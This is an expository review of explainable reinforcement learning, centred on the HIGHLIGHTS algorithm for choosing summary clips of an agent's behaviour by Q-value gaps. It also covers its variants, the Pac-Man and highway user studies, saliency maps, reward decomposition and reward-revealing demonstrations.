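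An operator in shared autonomy is partly protected from a misleading display because she knows what she wants. If the screen beside the assistive arm marks the cup and she wants the tissues, she can see the error. A convoy operator doesn't know whether there is fog ahead, so she has to judge the agent by the evidence she has. The arm's operator is in the same position when the question is about the world rather than her goal, such as whether an obstacle stands behind the box. Belsare and colleagues found higher trust with one of their displays for a robot arm, but that trust may or may not have been justified, because a trust rating doesn't show whether people relied on the arm at the right moments.

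One reply to the objection is to show the agent's uncertainty. On the vehicle missions, this helped people reject many more wrong plans, and their trust did not fall. The effect on opinions was less favourable in other experiments. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, found that adding uncertainty did not increase trust further. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), a study of another interface for managing unmanned vehicles, usability appeared to fall when the display showed uncertainty, but performance rose. If the aim is to help people catch mistakes, a display they like slightly less may be worth accepting.

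How much it helps to show uncertainty also depends on whether the agent is uncertain when it is likely to be wrong. A robot that assigns all its probability to the wrong goal has no uncertainty to show. Mullen's wristband had the same weakness, since it gave no signal when its robot was certain.

Training might also help, but teaching people how to use the interface isn't enough. In Wright and colleagues' experiment, participants had about an hour and a half of training and had to score 90% on an assessment before they could start. Those who weren't shown the agent's reasons still accepted more than half of its wrong suggestions. Training that showed people the agent failing, and why, would address complacency more directly, because it would give them a realistic idea of how often to check its work.

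Operators can also check an agent better when they have their own information. In a second convoy experiment, Wright and colleagues showed participants the possible hazards on both the original and proposed routes. Access to the agent's reasoning then had little effect on complacency, and the results varied more with participants' individual abilities. This may be because people who could compare the two routes on the map needed the agent's explanation less. The age of the report still appeared to do harm, as participants performed worse and decided more quickly, but Wright and colleagues conclude that more information about the surroundings can offset some of the damage from a confusing explanation.

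## How does HIGHLIGHTS choose which moments to show?

The man choosing between two driving programs will judge each one by the small part of its recordings that he sees. HIGHLIGHTS selects that part automatically, using the agent's Q-values.

Amir and Amir's formal definition of the task fixes the size of a summary at *k* clips of *l* steps each, but doesn't specify what makes one summary better than another. They list three considerations: how much the choice of action matters in a state, how varied the chosen states are, and how often the agent is likely to meet them. HIGHLIGHTS chooses states only by how much the choice of action matters. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also accounts for variety, but neither accounts for frequency.

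HIGHLIGHTS scores each state separately and keeps the clips around the states with the highest scores. There are too many possible summaries to compare them all, because a recording of 100,000 steps offers about 8 × 10²² ways to choose five starting points.

### Choosing, representing and presenting

Choosing the moments is only part of producing a summary. Amir and colleagues divide the work into three parts and illustrate them with robots that search for victims after an earthquake.

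*State extraction* selects the states to show, together with the agent's action in each. For a rescue robot, the selected states might include ones where a wrong move could bring down a ceiling.

*World-state representation* puts those states into terms people understand. The robot may base its decisions on raw sensor readings, but experts could reduce these to a map and the likelihood of a collapse in each area. If the designer does this before extraction, the algorithm also has fewer distinct states to choose from.

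The *interface* presents the summary and lets the user explore further. An operator might ask for the riskiest situations, or describe a rescue and ask what the robot would do. Amir and colleagues want her to do this in her own terms, without setting the algorithm's parameters. They also suggest showing her a simple summary and asking what she thinks the agent would do in other situations, so the system can adapt later summaries to how she generalises.

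HIGHLIGHTS is a method for state extraction, and keeping this separate from representation and interface helps to show where a problem lies. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an overview of the field, calls summaries inappropriate for tasks without visual input, such as those of a personal assistant. Amir and Amir make the narrower claim that video clips may not suit such an agent. The scoring rule doesn't use pictures, so an assistant with Q-values could keep the same extraction method and change only the representation and the interface.

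### Where the idea of an important state comes from

The score HIGHLIGHTS uses comes from research on how one agent can teach another. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) had an agent that had mastered a task advise a beginner on which action to take. The teacher could give advice only a limited number of times, mainly because a human student would have limited patience and attention. Amir and Amir limit the number of clips for much the same reason.

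To use the advice well, the teacher has to save it for moments that matter. Torrey and Taylor observed that games have calm moments, when any move will do, and tense ones, when a single move can win or lose. They measured the difference with this formula:

importance of a state = highest Q-value in that state − lowest Q-value in that state

The motorway exit in the earlier example has Q-values of −10 and −25, so its importance is 15. If two city streets lead home in 10 minutes and 10.5 minutes, the choice between them has an importance of 0.5.

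Torrey and Taylor plotted this score for trained agents in two tasks. In Pac-Man, where players eat pellets in a maze while ghosts chase them, the score rose in periodic peaks. In Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine rocks back and forth to climb a hill, the score also rose and fell, even though no single move wins or loses the task. HIGHLIGHTS would therefore find a "most important" moment in any recording, even if nothing decisive happened in it.

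Torrey and Taylor credit the formula to Clouse, who had used it to estimate a learner's confidence. They argue that it indicates importance better when the Q-values come from a teacher that has fully learned the task. HIGHLIGHTS takes the Q-values from the agent it summarises, which may have learned the task badly.

### The algorithm step by step

HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent in a simulator and builds the summary as it goes:

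1. At each step, the agent acts according to its policy. The algorithm adds the state and the action to a buffer that holds the latest *l* steps, and drops the oldest step when the buffer is full.
2. It calculates the importance of the state from the agent's Q-values.
3. If the summary has room, the algorithm accepts the state. If the summary is full, it accepts the state only if its importance exceeds the lowest in the summary, and then removes the clip with that lowest score.
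4. After accepting a state, it waits for a set number of steps and then copies the buffer into the summary. The resulting clip shows what led up to the key state and what followed.
5. It considers no other state until a minimum number of steps has passed since the key state, so that clips don't overlap.

The algorithm stops after a set number of simulations. HIGHLIGHTS can replace a clip later, so it doesn't need the importance threshold that a teacher using Torrey and Taylor's method needs to decide on the spot whether to give advice.

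Amir and Amir tested the algorithm on Pac-Man with these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Clips in the summary (*k*) | 5 |
| Steps in each clip (*l*) | 40 |
| Simulated games | 50 |
| Minimum gap after a key state | 50 steps |
| Steps shown after the key state | 10 |

Each clip contains 29 steps before the key state, the key state and 10 steps after it. Even if two key states are only 50 steps apart, 10 steps separate their clips. In Torrey and Taylor's version of the game, an episode lasted at most 2,000 steps. With the same limit, 50 games would produce at most 100,000 steps, and the viewer would see 200 of them.

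The algorithm doesn't need to store the whole recording. With these settings, it holds at most 240 steps, in five clips and the buffer. Amir and Amir chose this design to save time and memory, and to let the algorithm run while an agent is still learning. In their experiments, however, they made the summaries after training so that the clips reflected each agent's final policy.

Because the algorithm makes a single pass, it can miss an important state that comes soon after a less important one. Suppose it accepts a state with an importance of 60, and 20 steps later the agent reaches one with an importance of 300. The gap rule excludes the later state, and the clip has already ended, so the viewer never sees it. A similar crisis will probably come up in another game if it is a common kind, but may not if it is rare. Amir and Amir note that the algorithm is easy to adapt so that it records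 everything first and sorts the states by importance before choosing any.

The published pseudocode also doesn't empty the buffer between games, a flaw that is easy to fix. If a ghost catches Pac-Man five steps after a key state, the clip continues with the first five steps of the next game.

### A worked example

Suppose the summary has room for two clips. An agent with three possible actions reaches states A, B, C and D in that order, far enough apart that the gap rule does not matter.

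| State | Q-values of the three actions | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9, 9 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 50, 45, −50 | 100 | 5 |
| C | 49, 44, −48 | 97 | 5 |
| D | 30, 5, 10 | 25 | 20 |

HIGHLIGHTS uses the best-minus-worst column to measure importance. It accepts A and B because there is room for both. C has an importance of 97, so it replaces A, which has an importance of 1. D has an importance of 25, lower than that of B or C, so the algorithm rejects it. The finished summary shows B and C.

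B and C may be almost the same situation, such as a ghost closing in on Pac-Man in the same corridor. If so, the viewer learns the same thing from both clips. Amir and colleagues give the example of a rescue robot whose summary repeatedly shows it avoiding a collapse but never shows how it deals with fire or poor visibility.

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV is designed to prevent such repetition. It compares each new state only with the most similar state already in the summary, and replaces that state if the new one is more important. The designer has to supply a measure of similarity. If a list of numbers describes each state, this can be the ordinary geometric distance between the lists.

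Suppose C resembles B, and D resembles A. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV again starts with A and B. It compares C with B and rejects C, because 97 is less than 100. It then compares D with A and replaces A with D, because 25 is more than 1. The finished summary shows B and D. It includes D rather than C, which is nearly four times as important, because the algorithm never compares the two.

The result can depend on the order in which the agent meets the states. If B and C came first, and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV filled empty places in the same way as the basic algorithm, both would enter the summary. The state in the summary most similar to D would then be B or C, and both are more important than D, so D would never get in. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore makes repetition less likely but does not guarantee a varied summary.

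### The action that no agent would take

States B and C score highly because each has one terrible action. But in state B, an agent that has learned its Q-values is really choosing between actions worth 50 and 45, so the choice matters little. In state D, it would lose 20 by taking the second-best action. If the score is instead the gap between the two highest Q-values, D ranks first.

Amir and Amir warned that their measure might not make sense where an agent has many possible actions, because the agent would never consider the worst one. For example, a car on an empty motorway can always swerve into the barrier, so almost every moment of an uneventful drive would look important.

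Errors in the agent's estimates also tend to raise the scores of states with more actions. Suppose every action in a state is equally good, but the agent's estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The average gap between the highest and lowest estimates is then about 1.1 with two actions, 2.1 with four and 3.0 with nine. A junction in a maze offers more actions than a corridor, so it would tend to score higher even if the choice made no difference.

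Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran into this problem with the Atari version of Ms Pac-Man. Amir and Amir's version allows at most four moves, but the Atari version has nine actions, including four diagonal ones that the game converts into ordinary moves. Agents often ignored the redundant actions entirely, and these always had low Q-values. The lowest Q-value was therefore a poor measure of the danger Pac-Man was in, so the researchers used the gap in Q-value between the best and second-best actions instead. They kept the original gap, between the best and worst actions, for a simulated highway, where the car had five actions.

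In user experiments with Pac-Man, the summaries helped people identify an agent's priorities better than randomly chosen clips did, but on the highway they made no significant difference. Septon and colleagues suspect this is because the highway allows only a limited range of behaviour. The results don't show that the second-best gap works better, because the experiments did not compare the two gaps on the same agent, and the task and the number of clips also differed.

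The second-best gap also has a weakness when actions are redundant. Suppose "left" and "up-left" both take Pac-Man away from a ghost and have Q-values of 50, while "right" leads straight into the ghost and has a Q-value of −50. The second-best gap is zero, although the original gap is 100. The second-best gap works in this game only if the agent has learned to neglect one of the duplicates.

The second-best gap can also exclude moments that a cautious viewer would want to see. At a red light, a car can brake gently or firmly with nearly the same result, but it mustn't accelerate. The original gap would rank this moment highly and the second-best gap would not. The original gap is therefore better for checking whether the car avoids disasters. The second-best gap is more useful for learning which of several reasonable options the agent prefers.

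Amir and Amir suggested using the variance of the Q-values instead. In the worked example, B and C would still come first, because the standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) are about 0.5 for A, 46 for B, 45 for C and 11 for D. Variance should help more when there are many actions, because one terrible action among dozens of acceptable ones has less effect on the variance than on the original formula. The original formula is still used, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes a user study that compared written summaries with a HIGHLIGHTS baseline.

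### When the agent misjudges what matters

The importance score is reliable only if the agent's Q-values are accurate. Suppose a rescue robot reaches an unstable floor, where it can go forward, wait or turn back. A well-trained robot has Q-values of −60, 40 and 35 for these actions, so the state's importance is 100. A badly trained robot that has learned nothing about collapses has Q-values of 42, 40 and 38. It drives forward, but because the importance is only 4, the summary will probably leave the moment out. An operator who watched that summary would miss this dangerous flaw in the robot's policy.

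Errors in Q-values can also put trivial moments into a summary. The algorithm keeps the five highest scores from as many as 100,000 steps, so it favours states where a Q-value is badly wrong.

Amir and Amir recognised that a weak agent might fail to pick out the states that people consider important. They trained three Pac-Man agents, for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Participants clearly preferred HIGHLIGHTS to the simpler summaries only for the agent with the most training. Amir and Amir suggest that the other agents' less accurate Q-values may be part of the reason, though those agents also had fewer skills to show.

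As a remedy, they proposed combining the importance scores of several agents, but did not test this. If two better-trained robots gave the unstable floor scores of 100 and 90, averaging these with the weak robot's 4 would give about 65, probably enough to include the moment in the summary. The designer would first have to put the scores on a common scale, because an agent trained with rewards ten times as large has Q-values about ten times as large and would dominate the average. The method also needs other agents that do the same task. The man comparing two driving programs has two such agents, so he could use each program's Q-values to look for moments missing from the other's summary.

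### Scoring a whole run

Another of Amir and Amir's suggestions was to calculate importance for a whole trajectory. Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, developed a method for this. They multiply the original gap at each step by a measure of how close the agent is to its goal, and average the results over the run:

importance of a run = average of [(highest Q-value − lowest Q-value) × closeness to the goal]

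Closeness is the total reward the agent expects from its current state divided by the total it expects from the final state, ignoring any minus sign. It gave more consistent results than the other multipliers tested, including one that measures how firmly the policy favours a single action.

They tested the method on runs collected throughout an agent's training, so the set contained both good and bad behaviour. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft must land safely within 1,000 steps. The five runs with the highest average gap all reached that limit and earned an average reward of 117. When the ranking also included closeness, the top five runs averaged 319 steps and a reward of 207. In Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a jointed pendulum, the difference was much smaller, at 68.8 steps compared with 70.0.

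The researchers then took the top run from each ranking and tested alternatives to it. At each step in turn, they replaced the agent's action with a different one and let the agent follow its policy from there. Some of these alternatives improved on the run ranked first by the average gap, but none improved on the run ranked first by the new method.

Clifford F and colleagues conclude that their measure is better at identifying the best behaviour, but sorting runs by reward would also find the most successful ones, without calculating importance. Amir and Amir also wanted summaries to include failures. A buyer may need to see a lander that drifts about until time runs out, and the new measure ranks such runs lower.

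HIGHLIGHTS scores single moments and does not average over a run, so the results do not show that it chooses badly either. If a run of 1,000 steps contains one crisis with an importance of 100 and every other step has an importance of zero, its average is 0.1. HIGHLIGHTS would select the crisis, but a ranking by averages would place the run near the bottom.

The closeness measure also gives odd results when rewards are negative. In Acrobot the agent loses one point per step, so a state 50 steps from the goal has a value of roughly −50 and one five steps away has a value of roughly −5. With the minus signs ignored, the more distant state has the larger value and therefore gets more weight.

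Clifford F and colleagues evaluated their method by computation, without asking people to use the explanations. They acknowledge that it is less informative for a fully trained agent, whose runs are nearly all equally good, and suggest looking for a few critical states within a single run, which would bring the method closer to HIGHLIGHTS.

### Rare events look common

A clip shows what an agent did in a situation but not how often that situation arises. Suppose Pac-Man narrowly escapes a ghost in 1% of steps. Five steps picked at random would include an escape only about 5% of the time. HIGHLIGHTS could fill all five clips with escapes, and a viewer might conclude that the agent is constantly in trouble.

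Amir and Amir were concerned that participants in their experiments sometimes justified their choice of agent by pointing to a specific event. They recommend that a summary reflect how likely its states are, and that viewers be told this, so that they don't give one event too much or too little weight. They did not test this. A simple way to do it would be to caption each clip with a count, such as "twice in 50 games". The algorithm would need to recognise when a similar situation came up again, and the similarity measure in HIGHLIGHTS-DIV could help with that.

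### Agents without accessible Q-values

HIGHLIGHTS needs a Q-value for every action in every state it scores. This is awkward when actions are continuous, as when a driving program can set the steering wheel to any angle. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) identifies the reliance on discrete actions as a shared limitation of earlier summary methods, and instead compares agents by how far their behaviour diverges. A designer could keep the Q-value gap by dividing the steering angles into steps, but the lowest Q-value would then depend on how sharp a turn the designer included.

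Some agents learn a policy without learning a separate Q-value for each action. For agents of this kind, Clifford F and colleagues grouped similar states, then built a table of Q-values from the part of each agent that estimates future reward.

In other cases the Q-values exist, but the person making the summary cannot access them, as when a company buys an agent from a supplier. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) describes how to approximate the Q-values by training several neural networks on recordings of the agent.

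Estimates of this kind are least reliable for bad actions, which a trained agent rarely takes, but the best-minus-worst gap depends on the value of the worst action. In state B of the worked example, a trained agent always takes the action worth 50, so its recordings contain no example of the action worth −50. The networks in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* would have to estimate that value from other situations. Someone with a simulator could instead force the agent to take the untried action and record the reward that followed, much as Clifford F and colleagues did to produce their alternative runs.

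## Do people judge agents better after watching highlights?

Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS by asking people which of two Pac-Man agents should play on their behalf. The study used three agents, which had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants earned a base payment of $1.50, plus ten cents each time they picked the agent with the higher average. The videos did not show the score, so people had to judge the agents by how they played.

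After a tutorial and a quiz on the rules, each participant compared every pair of agents three times, each time with a different kind of summary. One kind used five clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. Another used the first clips of the agent's play, as if the viewer had watched from the start until she ran out of time. The third used random clips, which tend to show common situations.

### The odds of choosing the better agent

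Forty people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, took part in the first experiment. Their odds of choosing the better agent were 12.09 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with the opening clips, and 2.38 times higher than with random clips.

Odds are the number of right choices for each wrong one, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds in another. If people who saw random clips were right half the time, their odds would be 1. An odds ratio of 2.38 would then give people who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries 2.38 right choices for each wrong one, or about 70% right. The same ratio would raise 90% to only about 96%. A ratio of 12.09 would raise 25% to 80%, for example, so it doesn't mean that people were right 12 times as often.

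The advantage over random clips was small by the convention that Amir and Amir follow, in which a ratio between 1.5 and 3 is a small effect and one above 5 is large. They report a p-value of 0.001 for it, but their chi-squared value of 6.93 corresponds to about 0.008. Either value would be statistically significant.

HIGHLIGHTS beat the opening clips for all three pairs of agents, but it beat random clips significantly only when people compared the 400-game agent with the 2,000-game one. Amir and Amir think the two weaker agents were too similar for people to tell apart using any of these summaries, while the weakest and the best were so different that random clips were enough.

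### Why the opening clips misled people

The opening clips misled participants most when they compared the weakest agent with the best, which should have been the easiest pair to judge. Participants often described the best agent as risky, and one expected its "risky turns" to end its game first.

The best agent could escape ghosts and eat power pellets, which make ghosts edible for a short time. A ghost is worth 200 points and an ordinary pellet only ten, so staying near ghosts can raise the score. The opening clips did not show this skill, and viewers probably saw the agent take risks without seeing what it gained. The HIGHLIGHTS summary showed the skill, and people rated that summary much more helpful than the opening clips, with a median of 7 out of 7 in the direct comparison.

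The size of this effect may be partly due to chance. Amir and Amir mention that participants could see different random summaries, but they describe no such variation in the opening clips. If everyone watched the same opening, the ratio of 12.09 depends partly on how that one game began.

### What variety added

In the second experiment, 48 new participants compared the same agents, with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV in place of the opening clips. For the two weaker agents, the hardest pair, the odds of choosing correctly were 4.2 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with HIGHLIGHTS. The two methods did not differ significantly on the other pairs. The odds were 3.06 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, and 5.15 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. This time HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips on all three pairs.

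People in the second experiment did worse with HIGHLIGHTS on the hardest pair than people in the first, which made HIGHLIGHTS-DIV look better by comparison. The advantage of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV was still significant when Amir and Amir combined the HIGHLIGHTS results from both experiments.

Participants' comments suggest that they often chose between agents based on a single clip. Many mentioned that the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary of the weakest agent showed a ghost catching Pac-Man, or that the other agent ate ghosts. They correctly chose the better agent, but ghosts presumably catch that agent too. If the better agent's summary had shown this and the weaker agent's had not, the same reasoning would have led them to the wrong choice.

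### Adding a map of what the agent attends to

A clip shows what an agent does but not what it is responding to. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tried to fill this gap with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that contributed most to a decision.

Their agents were neural networks that played the Atari version of Pac-Man from the screen's pixels. To make a map, the software takes the Q-value of the chosen action and divides it among the units in the network's last hidden layer according to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share, and the shares in each layer add up to the original Q-value. Pixels with large shares appear in green on the video.

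The researchers trained three agents. The first learned from the ordinary game score, the second earned rewards only for eating power pills (the power pellets of the earlier experiments), and the third received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. The researchers divided 133 people into four groups, who watched either HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips or random ones, with or without saliency maps. Because a random summary can be unusually good or bad by luck, they made ten versions of the random summaries and gave participants different ones.

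Participants first described each agent's strategy and chose, from six objects such as ghosts or cherries, up to three that mattered most to the agent. They gained points for right objects and lost points for wrong ones. Then they chose which agent in each pair should play for them, and earned a bonus for each right choice.

| | Random clips | Random clips with maps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with maps |
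|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right choices of agent | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Score for choosing objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |

People who watched random clips without maps did hardly any better than the 50% expected from guessing. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV significantly improved people's choice of objects with or without maps, but it significantly improved their choice of agent only without maps. The benefit found in 2018 therefore seems to extend to agents based on neural networks.

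The maps produced no significant improvement. The most encouraging result was in the written descriptions, where people who watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips averaged 2.13 points with maps and 1.50 without. With maps, more people noticed that the agents attended mainly to the area around Pac-Man. Choosing clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped more people recognise what each agent was trying to get.

Most people did not mention the maps when they justified their answers. Huber and colleagues suggest that the green areas were hard to follow in a video. They had also found that the maps changed little between some actions, so those maps can't explain why Pac-Man went left and not right. The maps were also easy to misread. In pilot studies, some people admired an agent whose attention was spread across the screen because they thought it was considering more information, when it hadn't learned what was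 important. Participants with a background in AI seemed to choose agents better with maps than without, but there were only 17 of them across the four groups.

### Adding the rewards behind a choice

Septon and colleagues replaced the maps with reward decomposition, which shows how much of each kind of reward an agent expects from an action. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each kind of reward and takes the action with the highest total. For example, a driving agent might expect a move to the left lane to earn 6 points for speed, 9 for lane changes and 1 for keeping right, a total of 16. A bar chart shows that lane changes account for most of that value, which a map of the road could not show.

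The researchers used the same four-group design with 127 people for a simulated highway and 159 for Pac-Man. Participants saw pairs of rewards, such as speed and lane changes, and said which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent between them. The groups with bar charts saw still images of the key moments instead of clips, because the charts take time to read.

The charts significantly improved people's answers in both settings. Without charts, HIGHLIGHTS significantly beat random clips only in Pac-Man. With charts, choosing the moments with HIGHLIGHTS rather than at random made no significant difference overall.

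Septon and colleagues suspect that the charts suited the task too well, since people had to name the reward an agent valued more and the charts nearly displayed the answer. The still images also left out the movement before and after each key moment. The experiments therefore don't show how much the choice of moments would matter if people had both a chart and a clip.

The combination seemed to help when an agent's priorities were close together. The table shows how many people answered correctly about a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and about a Pac-Man agent that valued edible ghosts slightly more than ordinary pills.

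| | Driving agent | Pac-Man agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments with charts | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments with charts | 55% | 31% |

Guessing among the three possible answers would be right 33% of the time. For the driving agent, people shown the combination did better than guessing, but their lead over people shown charts of random moments could have been due to chance. For the Pac-Man agent, no group beat guessing, and the best summaries only made a common misunderstanding less frequent.

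In these designs, the summary selects the moments worth explaining, and the reward chart or saliency map adds a reason for what the agent does in them. A saliency map needs only access to the finished network, but a reward chart needs an agent that learned separate Q-values during training. The man choosing between two driving programs could add reward charts only if the suppliers had built the programs that way.

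### Choosing, predicting and describing

Huber and colleagues treat choosing the better of two agents as a measure of appropriate trust, but this choice only requires people to rank the agents. A person could correctly pick the better of two dangerous driving programs and still be wrong to let it drive.

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, used a task closer to that decision. Participants corrected an agent's moves in a simple grid game over five rounds, then chose whether to play the next game themselves or let the agent play it. Their bonus depended on the score, so they had to compare the agent with a realistic alternative.

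The right choice also depends on what "better" means. Huber and colleagues used the average game score. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), another study of Pac-Man agents, an agent trained to fear ghosts scored 944 points on average and survived for about 6,490 steps, while one that hunted edible ghosts scored 2,036 points and survived for 708. Someone who chose the cautious agent because it stayed alive would have understood it well, but the choice would be wrong if only the score counted. A buyer comparing two driving programs faces a similar problem if one is faster and the other is safer.

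Predicting an agent's next action takes different knowledge from judging which agent is better. A viewer may predict that two driving programs will both brake at a red light, but that doesn't help him choose between them. He may also know that a Pac-Man agent hunts ghosts but not which way it will turn at the next junction. Amir and Amir proposed testing whether summaries help people predict actions or work with an agent, but their experiments tested neither.

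The results for saliency maps show that one test can't replace another. When Huber and colleagues added maps to random clips, the share of correct choices between agents rose from 54% to 65%, but the score for choosing important objects fell by half. Neither change was significant in their tests, which looked only for improvements. Still, a designer who had run only one of the tests would have been inclined to keep or drop the maps depending on which test it was.

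Of these tasks, describing an agent's strategy probably comes closest to testing a person's mental model, but the descriptions are hard to score. Two of the researchers decided in advance which objects should matter to each agent, based on its rewards. A neural network may not attend to those objects as a person would, and Huber and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet establish how such an agent truly reasons.

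Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, used a task with a definite answer. They trained Pac-Man agents to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. One hundred people then tried to identify an agent's goal from four kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Right answers (guessing = 25%) |
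|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Text describing its next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

Only the videos helped people identify every goal clearly more often than chance. The reward forecasts worked mainly for the agent that tried to lose a life, because it was the only one that expected negative rewards. Even with the videos, people confused similar strategies. Of 100 answers about the dot-eating agent, 46 said it was after pills and ghosts, and only 41 were right.

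### Confidence and accuracy

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In Amir and Amir's first experiment, people chose more accurately between the 400-game and 2,000-game agents with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. In the second experiment, HIGHLIGHTS again improved accuracy over random clips but not confidence. For the easiest pair of agents, people were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with HIGHLIGHTS, but not significantly more accurate.

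Amir and Amir suggest that viewers can't tell what a short summary has left out, so they may think they have seen enough. Some details of the first experiment are unclear because the paper reports opposite confidence results for the same pair of agents, but the mismatch does not depend on those results.

Later studies also found that people's confidence and ratings did not reliably match their accuracy. In experiments by Septon and colleagues, reward charts improved people's answers but did not make them more confident or satisfied than HIGHLIGHTS clips did. Towers and colleagues found that people were often highly overconfident, and that their ratings of how easy or understandable an explanation was did not correlate with their accuracy. More confident answers were more often right with the videos, but less often right with the text describing the next action.

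In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation, because ratings measure only their opinions. Someone using a summary to make a real decision also needs a way to test their understanding. Septon and colleagues ask how a system could tell people when they have misunderstood an agent. It could stop an unfamiliar clip just before the key action, ask the viewer what will happen next, and then play the rest.

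### Games, crowd workers and short clips

Most of this evidence comes from Pac-Man, whose rules take only a few minutes to teach. These researchers compared HIGHLIGHTS with random clips in only one other setting, the highway simulation, and found no benefit from HIGHLIGHTS there. Well-chosen clips might be more useful for real driving, which is more varied than the simulation, but no experiment here tested that.

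The participants were mostly crowd workers, and some paid little attention. Huber and colleagues excluded 11 of their 133 participants from the choice between agents for not watching enough of the videos. In the highway study, Septon and colleagues removed 37 of 164 people for failing an attention check or finishing suspiciously fast. A safety inspector would have more reason to watch carefully and would know more about the task, so the benefit could be quite different for her.

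The clips were also very short. At the playback speed that Huber and colleagues describe, each lasted about three seconds, so people judged an agent from roughly 15 seconds of play. Someone buying a driving program could watch for an hour. The advantage of highlights over random clips might then shrink, because an hour of random clips would include many of the common difficult moments. But the advantage could grow for rare dangers. If a situation arises in one clip out of 10,000, 100 random clips have only about a 1% chance of including it.

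Differences between real products may also be harder to see than those between the Pac-Man agents. The best of those agents scored 69% more than the weakest, and even the pair hardest to tell apart differed by 21%. Two driving programs might behave almost identically except in an emergency that neither program's recordings contain, and no selection of clips from those recordings could show the difference.

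No direct replication of the 2018 experiments seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The study by Huber and colleagues comes closest, but Ofra Amir, who co-developed HIGHLIGHTS, co-wrote both that study and the one by Septon and colleagues. She also co-wrote the 2025 study of updated agents, in which people were better at judging an update after seeing the old and new versions on a board where their scores differed most. This result supports the general idea of choosing demonstrations carefully, but the method compares two agents' scores and does not use HIGHLIGHTS's measure of importance.

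The independent experiment by Towers and colleagues comes closest to a null result, since people performed near chance on most goals with three of its four explanations. It did not include HIGHLIGHTS, and the only method that succeeded shows video. Other researchers already treat HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as the standard baseline, as *From Actions to Words* did when it tested written summaries. However, the evidence that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helps people comes almost entirely from one game.

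## What other rules can choose the moments to show?

HIGHLIGHTS picks the moments with the largest gap between Q-values, regardless of who will watch them. If a good summary lets people predict what the agent would do in situations they haven't seen, a program can instead search for the clips that make this easiest. The program needs a model of how people generalise from examples to do this.

### Clips that reveal the reward

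One model assumes that people infer an agent's goal, then work out how it would pursue that goal in other situations. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, and engineers usually use it to let a robot learn what a person wants. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) reverses the roles, so that the robot chooses the examples and the person infers the reward.

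Suppose a passenger wants to know whether a self-driving car is hurried or cautious, and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. The car is hurried. One clip shows it cruising along an empty road. Both kinds of car are equally likely to do that, so her probabilities stay at 0.5. Another clip shows it speeding up to merge ahead of another car. A hurried car would do this with probability 0.8, and a cautious car with probability 0.1. Multiplying each number by 0.5 gives 0.40 and 0.05, and rescaling these to add up to 1 gives her a probability of 0.89 that the car is hurried.

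The program adds clips one at a time, each time choosing the one that most raises the modelled viewer's belief in the true reward. Its choices can differ from those of HIGHLIGHTS, which would favour a clip of the car braking for a stopped lorry. A hurried car and a cautious car would both brake, so that clip would not help the passenger tell which one she was in.

Huang and colleagues described a car's reward as a weighted sum of features, such as its distance from other cars, its acceleration and how much it turns. They assumed the viewer knows the features but not the weights. A perfect reasoner would rule out any weights under which another path would have been even slightly better than the one in the clip, and a single clip was enough for such a viewer to identify the true weights. Real people can't make such fine distinctions, so the researchers also modelled five less exact viewers.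 In the version that worked best, the viewer rules out a set of weights only if it would have produced a path clearly different from the one shown.

They tested the clips on 161 people, who watched a simulated car on a three-lane road with one other car. Participants then chose which of four paths matched the car's driving style in each of six new situations. Confidence raised their score when they were right and lowered it when they were wrong. People who saw the clips from the best inexact model scored significantly higher than those who saw the single clip meant for a perfect reasoner (p = 0.025). They did not score significantly higher than 28 other people who saw the car in eight random situations (p = 0.23).

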